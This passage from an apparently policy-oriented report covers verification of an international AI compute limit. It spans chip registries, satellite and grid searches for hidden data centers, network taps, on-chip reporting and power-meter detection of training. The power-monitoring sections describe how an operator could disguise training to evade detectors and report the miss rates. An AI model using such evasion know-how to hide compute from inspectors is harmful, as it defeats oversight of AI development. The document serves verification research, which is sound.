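Estimates of China's total differ partly because they cover different things. ChinaTalk puts it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

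| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million includes legally purchased chips and Huawei's chips, but not smuggled chips, chips used remotely or those from most of the smaller Chinese chipmakers. A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at about 2.8 million, by working backward from the computing needs of China's AI models, but ChinaTalk considers the number accurate only to within a factor of ten. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on verified Chinese systems and treats those figures as a lower bound.

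China's official totals use another unit. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article quotes a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second. The comment does not give the numerical precision, and the answer changes with it:

If officials counted 8-bit operations: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.8 million H100-equivalents

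If they counted 16-bit operations: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million chips inside China. The official total is close to that estimate if it refers to 16-bit operations, but less than half of it if it refers to 8-bit operations. An inspector who did not know which precision the official total referred to could wrongly conclude that a million chips were hidden.

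China's plans have the same problem. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports a government target that could mean either 5 million or 10 million H100-equivalents. A treaty would have to specify the numerical precision and whether companies may count the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

Comparing chips at an agreed precision still distorts some ratings. Some chips cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI divides their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives them half the rating they would get if both were measured at 16 bits. Rating chips by arithmetic speed also leaves out memory. Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with export rules, and these amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has so much fast memory that ChinaTalk considers it arguably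 better than an H100 at inference. Chips with slower arithmetic, like the H20, help explain why, according to Yam News, China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its AI compute.

### A registry from factory to disposal

Governments could replace many of these estimates with records from a chip registry. Each stage of a chip's life would need its own entry and its own check:

| Stage | What the registry records | How inspectors could check |
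|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and model | Compare output with wafers, memory and packaging used |
| Sale or transfer | New owner and destination | Match the seller's report with the buyer's |
| Installation | Data center | Confirm that the chip has arrived |
| Operation | Any move to another site | Cameras, spot inspections and location checks |
| Disposal | Date of destruction | Watch the destruction |

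*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could create a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are in less than a year. Fewer than twenty plants fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start there. Chips could still go missing on the way to a data center. This is more serious under a low limit, because a violator would need fewer missing chips to exceed it.

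Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. The think tank CNAS has proposed requiring companies to notify the US government about chip transfers. A US rule of November 2026 requires reports on certain transfers to five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

#### Spot inspections

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip at a site. Suppose that 1% of the declared chips are missing. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

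1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of chips inspectors need to check is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million. But it rises as the missing share shrinks. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. At a site with a million H100s, that 0.1% would be 1,000 chips, more than sixty times the limit at which the Scher draft requires registration.

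A sample shows only what is present on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest cameras and controls at the site's perimeter if inspectors worry that someone could remove chips between visits. They also suggest, as the Scher draft does, concentrating chips in fewer data centers.

#### Location checks

Some chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The owner reveals only a general location, and no inspector has to enter the building.

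The check depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a highly capable state. In late 2024 they estimated that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop, plus about a year to manufacture and attach to existing chips.

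#### Disposal

An owner could hide a registered chip by falsely reporting that it had been disposed of. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check the chip's serial number against the register and watch the chip being destroyed. This work would grow quickly as chips from the present boom wore out.

### Chips already sold

A registry that included only new chips would still cover most of the world's compute fairly soon. If the total stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the registry began would supply 40% of the world's compute after one year and 16% after two, or less as some wear out.

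But the older chips would still work, and nobody has tracked them since they left the factory. The chipmaker's records may list only the first buyer, which could be a server maker or a distributor. A government can order owners to declare their chips and compare the declarations with sales records. This could reveal a gap like the one at Megaspeed, but not where the missing chips went. Inspectors can't attach a location device to a chip they haven't found, and Scher and Thiergart say a lost AI chip is hard to find because it is difficult to tell apart from any other computer at a distance.

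Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, only about 5% of the 2025 total. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, most of whom may have nothing to hide. But the Scher draft sets its registration limit at 16 chips, and a million chips in groups of that size would make more than 60,000 clusters. Inspectors would have to look for them with satellite images, power records and informants.

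## Can undeclared data centers be found?

Whether inspectors can find an undeclared data center depends mainly on its size. Satellite images reveal most data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, so inspectors would need electricity records or help from people who know about the site.

### Satellite images

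Three features outside a modern AI data center distinguish it from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The cooling equipment, rectangular units with fans on top, usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Backup generators stand in rows beside the building. A substation, which adjusts the voltage of grid power, looks like a gray slab covered with metal boxes and cables. In sharp images, analysts can also follow the power lines leading to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

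Construction is easier to spot than operation because it changes a wide area of land over many months. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show cleared ground and new buildings. After Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the discovery by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

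Images can also show whether a company's claims are true. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after local residents complained.

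Heat is another clue, so Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop running. Commercial thermal images are improving, and a satellite launched in March 2026 can show details as small as 3.5 meters. But neither thermal images nor ordinary photographs are likely to show whether a data center contains AI chips or other computers.

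Epoch AI, a small research group, has compiled a list of data centers, mostly from public sources. As of December 3, 2026, it estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, up from 15% a year earlier. However, the owners were generally not hiding these sites, and most searches began with a news report, an announcement or another lead.

Searching a whole country without leads is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers this way, because some look too generic. It says automated searching is still mostly conceptual.

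### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Once researchers have found a site, they can estimate its computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data center's cooling has to match its power use. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

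Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, then estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They convert the result into power for computing equipment:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow that corresponds to about 212 MW.

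Few estimates are that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had used the same comparisons to adjust its method, so the method may be less accurate at new sites. Researchers can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when it mistook condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

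The final step is to divide the power by what each chip needs. An H100 uses about 1.45 kilowatts once its share of the server and networking equipment is included, so 100 MW would support:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 69,000 H100s

If the cooling estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 138,000.

Not knowing the type of chip adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The same power would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Satellite estimates could reveal a large undeclared site, but they are too rough to show whether a country is 10% over its limit.

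### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the visible signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller. The training times below use the same assumptions as the earlier worked example, in which chips average 40% of their peak 16-bit rate.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Detection from outside, without concealment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
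|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly possible | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, also common on hospitals and hotels | Much harder | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | No distinctive sign | 10 months | 80 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, but in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

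The 10 MW figure rests on one small test. Joshua Clymer tested a program he developed in 2025 to recognize data centers. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of only 3.2 MW, so its performance between 3.2 and 10 MW is unknown. A perfect detection rate also doesn't show how many factories the program would mistake for data centers, which matters a great deal in a search of millions of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

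These results apply to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. If sites are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden site. That isn't very reassuring, since a million H100s in one place could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise predicts that well-hidden data centers with strong security would be hard to find using satellite images, public information and inspections of suspect sites.

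Satellites would be far more useful for enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one. If a treaty banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, a data center just too small for satellites to find would need most of a year to break the ban. Under the Scher draft, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same data center could break the ban in three days.

### Searching the power grid

Electricity records could reveal sites that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether US authorities could find an undeclared site with just 16 H100s, the size at which the Scher draft requires registration. With its share of the server, each chip draws about 1 kilowatt in practice. Cooling adds about 60%:

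16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the site would use as much electricity as about 20 households. Parshall considers this far too much to go unnoticed on a home's meter.

Loads this large are more common among businesses. About 943,000 American commercial buildings, or 16% of the total, average more than 25 kW. But most businesses use much less power at night, whereas AI chips run around the clock. The load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use, is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a site that trains continuously. Parshall looked at 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW and found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If smaller buildings are similar, a national search would flag about 7,000 ordinary buildings, few enough for inspectors to visit.

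Utilities could also monitor feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to a neighborhood. At night, a 26 kW site switching on stands out clearly from the normal variation in a feeder's load. But the United States has about 200,000 feeders, and one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month. Average use and load factor are therefore more practical signs for a first search.

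#### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities already find hidden users of about this size. Sacramento's utility, looking for cannabis growers, sent police the addresses of customers who used more than a set amount of power, which by 2023 was an average of 3.8 kW. The practice led to a lawsuit. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and eventually compared the power entering each feeder with the total on customers' bills. It says it reduced theft by more than 80%.

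These cases are encouraging, but comparing supply with bills reveals only power that nobody pays for, and an AI developer could pay. Most of the cases Parshall collected involved theft or businesses on household tariffs, so the utilities had a financial reason to investigate. They would have no such reason to look for an AI site whose developer paid the bills, so a regulator would have to require the search.

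The record on cryptocurrency mining, which also runs computers around the clock, is less encouraging. Iran's state grid company reported in 2025 that the authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, while an official estimated that 700,000 were still running. China banned mining in 2021 and ordered checks for abnormal electricity use. Yet researchers at Cambridge estimated that in September of that year, only a few months into the crackdown, China had 22% of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity, up from almost none in August. They attributed this to underground mining.

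#### How many inspections?

Utilities cannot directly pick out an AI site that shares an electricity meter with a much larger user, its host. Parshall assumes that the host must draw, on average, at least five times as much power as the site, because a smaller ratio would look suspicious. On this assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States could host a 16-chip site. Inspectors could visit a random sample of them.

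Developers can spread a training run over many smaller sites, although the cost rises as they do so. This also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose there are *k* hidden sites among *N* possible hosts, and inspectors visit a share *s* of the hosts. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *s*)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability must fall to 0.05:

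(1 − *s*)ᵏ = 0.05, so the number of inspections is *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

Parshall estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 130 sites of 16 chips to finish within two years:

235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/130)) ≈ 5,400

That is about 2,700 inspections a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000.

The number changes greatly with the size of the run. The first row below extends Parshall's figures to the Scher draft's ban.

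| Training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections over two years | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 182,000 | 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,300 | 540 | 270 |

The largest runs are the easiest to catch because they need so many sites. But inspectors would have to make about three times as many visits a year as OSHA to enforce the Scher draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Random inspections would therefore work well for the higher registration limits that others have proposed, but poorly for the Scher draft's limit of 16 chips.

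Larger data centers are harder to hide. Parshall calculates that completing a 10²⁷ FLOP run at one site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask that much, and all belong to well-documented industries. Parshall also expects satellites to detect a data center of this size, but bases this on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW, so this is not independent confirmation.

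#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit its host. If they did so only half the time, they would need twice as many visits for the 10²⁶ run, about 5,300 a year. Repeat visits might help less than expected, since a site hidden well enough to escape one inspection may also escape the next. Inspectors would also have to know roughly what size of site to look for. Without that knowledge, Parshall puts the number for a 10²⁶ run at about 6,700 a year, even if every visit succeeds. (He discloses that AI wrote the appendices, which contain the calculations for imperfect visits and most details of the utility cases.)

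Legal limits could also matter. About 85% of American commercial meters already record use at least every hour, but Parshall does not address whether the government may collect all this data, though he notes that American law protects businesses less than homes against searches.

Parshall's two most important assumptions are that sites draw their power from the grid and that inspectors can trust the readings. Both are reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that breaks its laws, because the company does not control the utility and officials can check the meter or demand records.

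### Why a rival state is harder to check

A government hiding its own data center could control the utilities, the meters and the inspectors' access. Foreign inspectors would have little reason to trust its electricity records, and the government could also power the site from outside the public grid. Random inspections would be difficult too, because thousands of factories and offices would have to admit foreign officials. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of places that could hide a data center, so a country with more heavy industry than the United States would probably need more.

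Satellites are the main exception, because they can photograph a country without its permission. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows that outside researchers can estimate the capacity of a large data center in China. But those researchers also had company disclosures, and the site is 170 MW, far above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult.

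Intelligence agencies have other methods, but these work better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Ground sensors placed nearby can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground. Intercepted communications may reveal little, because most of the data traffic in a training cluster never leaves the building. Agencies could also use suppliers' records, since data centers buy a lot of specialized equipment besides chips.

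### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information on hidden data centers in a rival state. A data center needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment vendors. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing such people and protecting those who come forward. They expect whistleblowers to be most valuable to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about hidden stocks of chips.

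Experience with electricity theft suggests that tips can be very useful. Parshall reports that in 2013, five British energy suppliers got 24% of their leads from tip-offs, police and similar sources, and 8% from data analysis. In Spain in 2024, the utility Endesa found theft in about 20% of inspections that followed a citizen's tip. A random visit in the 130-site example would find a hidden AI site about once in 1,800 attempts. Even if tips about AI sites were only a hundredth as reliable as Endesa's, following one would be nearly four times as likely to succeed as a random visit.

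The chance of a leak also grows with the number of people involved. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 95% with 300 people, but 18% with 20. A run spread over 130 sites would involve many hosts, electricians and technicians, any of whom might notice something unusual. A single small site would involve far fewer people, so whistleblowers, like satellites, are less likely to reveal small projects than large ones.

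Scher and colleagues argue that states will sign a strict treaty only if many people fear advanced AI, and that some of those people would report violations. This argument is plausible for a company in an open society, but less convincing for a secret military project whose staff believe in the work or fear prison. Scher and colleagues treat human sources as a supplement to other methods. Inspectors would still have to visit the site to confirm a tip, and the accused government might refuse to let them in.

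## Can inspectors tell what a declared data center is doing?

A complete registry would show inspectors where every chip is, which is enough for a capacity limit, but not what each chip is computing. Any rule about use, such as the Scher draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, needs a further check because operators can switch the same chips between inference and training within hours.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the declared work ran as the operator described it and that the chips did nothing else. Most methods do only one of these checks well.

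| Method | What inspectors must trust | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running logged work | A cluster that both sides have secured | Whether declared work ran as stated | Needs years of research |
| Network taps | The tap, and a search for other connections | A fingerprint of all data entering or leaving | Prototype possible in months |
| Restricted links between chips | Network equipment and seals | Very little, but large training becomes impractical | Small changes to existing equipment |
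| On-chip reporting | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Code, data and models | Basic versions now, secure ones in years |
| External power meters | The inspectors' own meter and its calibration | Whether training is running, and roughly how much work | Meters in months, but untested at full scale |
| Resident inspectors | Their own staff | Hardware and cabling, not computation | Almost immediate |
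| Verified shutdown | Meters and seals | That the chips are off | Almost immediate |

### Re-running a sample of the work

To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. But each company's records cover only its own chips, and regulators have to trust the company that they are accurate. Ansari points out that governments have so far relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check.

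Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger method in 2023, which is to repeat some of the work and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues describe a version of it, as do Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). In outline, it works like this:

1. The operator saves its code, data and results as it works, and gives inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but any change to the file produces a different hash.
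2. Inspectors later choose some of the records at random.
3. The operator sends those records to a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured. The hashes prove that nobody has altered the records.
4. The cluster repeats the work and compares the results. Inspectors learn little more than whether the work passed.

The inspectors supply and run the trusted cluster, while the operator controls what information leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". AI calculations also rarely give identical numbers when repeated, so the comparison has to allow some difference, and a dishonest operator might exploit that allowance. Baker and colleagues list better tests for faked results among the unsolved research problems.

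Re-running declared work reveals nothing about work the operator left out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest adding up the chip-hours, to show that too few remain unexplained for a violation. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s accounts for 95% of its chip-hours over 30 days. The other 5% comes to 3.6 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit rate, as in the earlier worked example, that is enough for:

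3.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a twentieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but five times the threshold for the Scher draft's ban. Chip-hour accounting could therefore support a high threshold long before it was precise enough to support a low one.

### Network taps and restricted links

Inspectors could also record the data that goes in and out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world. It hashes all the data that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash, and a trusted cluster checks whether the declared work explains that data. As with spot inspections of chips, a few thousand random checks would very probably catch an operator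 who had falsified 0.1% of the records.

The device splits the light in the optical cables so that each side gets its own copy of the signal. Each can check the hashes on its own equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Inspectors would still have to search the site for other connections.

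A tap at the edge of the site makes a secretly trained model much less useful, because neither the model nor its answers can easily leave the building unrecorded. It doesn't directly detect the training, though. Taps on the links between chips would give more direct evidence, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require companies to redesign proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip.

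Inspectors could instead make those links too slow for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can still carry text answers, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange during training.

To see the difference, suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and sends each one in a packet of about 200 bytes. It needs a link of 20 million bytes per second. If several groups trained a model with a trillion weights together, each would have to send about two trillion bytes at every step:

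2 trillion ÷ 20 million = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

An ordinary training step takes about a second. The Google DeepMind method mentioned earlier needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 28 hours to 17 minutes. That is still about a thousand times as long as an ordinary step, though better methods could narrow the gap.

Limits on the links between groups of chips would work better with a high training threshold, because each group can still train a model by itself. On the same assumptions as before, a group of 128 H100s would take more than sixty years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴. Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never have to see the operator's code. But the operator could no longer use the site for large training runs that the treaty permits.

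Another option is a chip that can only do inference. Several companies now sell chips specialized for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to Scher and Thiergart's work, warns that a determined state might still train models on them. A treaty would need chips designed to prevent training.

### Reports from the chips themselves

Chips can report on their own work in much more detail than any outside device can. Some recent AI chips already support Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted, runs only an approved program on it and signs the result. With further development, a chip could issue certificates that identify which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer.

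Inspectors would have to trust everyone who designed and made the chip, which would be hard for American inspectors examining Huawei's chips or Chinese inspectors examining Nvidia's. Such features also have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

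The H100 also has counters that track operations, memory use and power. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used similar readings to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but accuracy fell to 43% against the most effective method of disguising it. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest on-chip option against an operator who wants to cheat.

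Ansari describes a design for purpose-built meters that would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip and use less than 1% of an H100's area. But Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to spread widely enough. Rapid growth could shorten the second stage, because chips with meters would soon supply most of the world's compute, though older chips would still need another check.

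### Listening for training in the power supply

With a power meter outside the chips, inspectors don't have to trust the operator's hardware. When a large model is being trained, all the chips compute for a fraction of a second, then pause to exchange results before the next step. The cycle takes about a second, and power use drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Inference has no regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could detect the training cycle.

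The rhythm is not perfectly regular. Each step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested cable slows all the others. In simulations, a test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes:

1. Divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
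2. In each frame, measure how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the rest.
3. Find the best path through the frames. A path scores well if it follows a strong tone, and loses points each time it changes frequency.
4. Report training if the score is higher than 99% of recordings without a large training run would reach.

When the operator did not try to hide training runs, this method detected at least 96% of them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

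A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for constant monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. Each one gets a weight that depends on *p*, the share of innocent recordings that score at least as high:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

An average innocent recording, with a *p* of 0.5, gets a weight of about 0.7. The most suspicious possible recording gets about 35. The test multiplies the weights as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two of the most suspicious recordings in a row would trigger an alarm within ten minutes, whereas ordinary inference tends to push the product down. The test's target false-alarm rate is 0.1% per run, however long inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false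 alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried eight ways of disguising training, most of which barely helped. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It missed the other 13%, and would have missed nearly all of them however long inspectors watched.

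Hiding training also took extra compute. In a small experiment, the operator needed 93% more to train an equally good model with the strongest disguise. With that overhead, a run that normally takes 29 days would take about 56, giving whistleblowers and inspectors more time to discover it. The experiment used a tiny model on a single chip, so the overhead for a leading model could be quite different.

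The detection rates come entirely from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real data center. Some bulk inference, other repetitive computing jobs and the chips' own power controls can produce a similar rhythm, and so would a small training run that the treaty allows. An alarm would justify a closer look at a site but would not prove a violation.

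#### Tests on real chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They could tell training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models their software had not seen. Some ways of disguising the work reduced the detection rate to as low as 48%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

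In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work on one H200 and looked for anything that differed from it, instead of teaching software to recognize training. With this method, inspectors don't need to predict how an operator might disguise training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

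The monitor's reliability depends on the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, which inspectors will notice. But if the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. Inspectors can test the monitor by running training they know about, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every bad recording. They would have to supervise the recording closely, which requires access to the chips and some cooperation from the operator.

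#### How much hidden work can a meter rule out?

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. The energy that a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so the same electricity bill can correspond to very different amounts of work. The three authors of the October study examined this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Their limit on hidden work comes from an energy budget:

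hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

On Nvidia A100s, this limit was 116% of all the work the chips could do in the declared number format. It can exceed 100% because chips run faster in simpler formats. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes the worst value for every unknown at once, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. Inspectors can therefore learn very little about the total from a power meter alone.

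The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors re-ran the declared work and could also observe the chips' operating settings. That is a large improvement, but if the same figure held for a site with a million H100s, the hidden share could still complete 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about twenty days.

### Resident inspectors and shutdown

On-site inspectors can start almost immediately. MIRI expects them to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They can see an unexpected cable or a missing seal, but not what a chip is calculating. They are mainly useful for protecting the other methods, because a meter or tap is useful only if nobody can bypass it.

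Koopmanschap and Barten think that continuous access, combined with cameras, meters, on-chip reports and re-running, would be technically enough to prevent violations at declared sites. If doubts remained about some chips, the operator would switch them off, as in the Scher draft, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole site.

Shutdown is the easiest state to verify. Inspectors can tell that a supposedly idle hall is running without interpreting patterns in its power supply, because working chips draw so much power. But a shutdown hurts customers and the company. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that better monitoring would make an agreement more acceptable because harmless work could continue.

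### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers:

- security features on the chips
- network taps
- power meters and similar sensors, together with re-running
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that each layer could eventually verify compliance largely on its own. The layers that rely on people are the most ready. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that kind would be hard to staff without risking a leak. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

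Layers of verification are most valuable when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a power meter misses 13% of disguised runs, and staff would independently report half of all violations. Only 6.5% of disguised runs would go undetected by both. But if one mistake, such as leaving part of a hall out of camera view, defeats several layers, the figure will be higher.

Extra layers of verification also do not help if they all check the same thing, because a cheating state would choose whichever part of the system was weakest. For example, six excellent ways to monitor declared sites would not make up for a poor search for undeclared ones.

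More monitoring also means more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors who tested 1,000 innocent sites would expect about one false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely and, if doubts remain, demand a temporary pause.

#### How long would it take?

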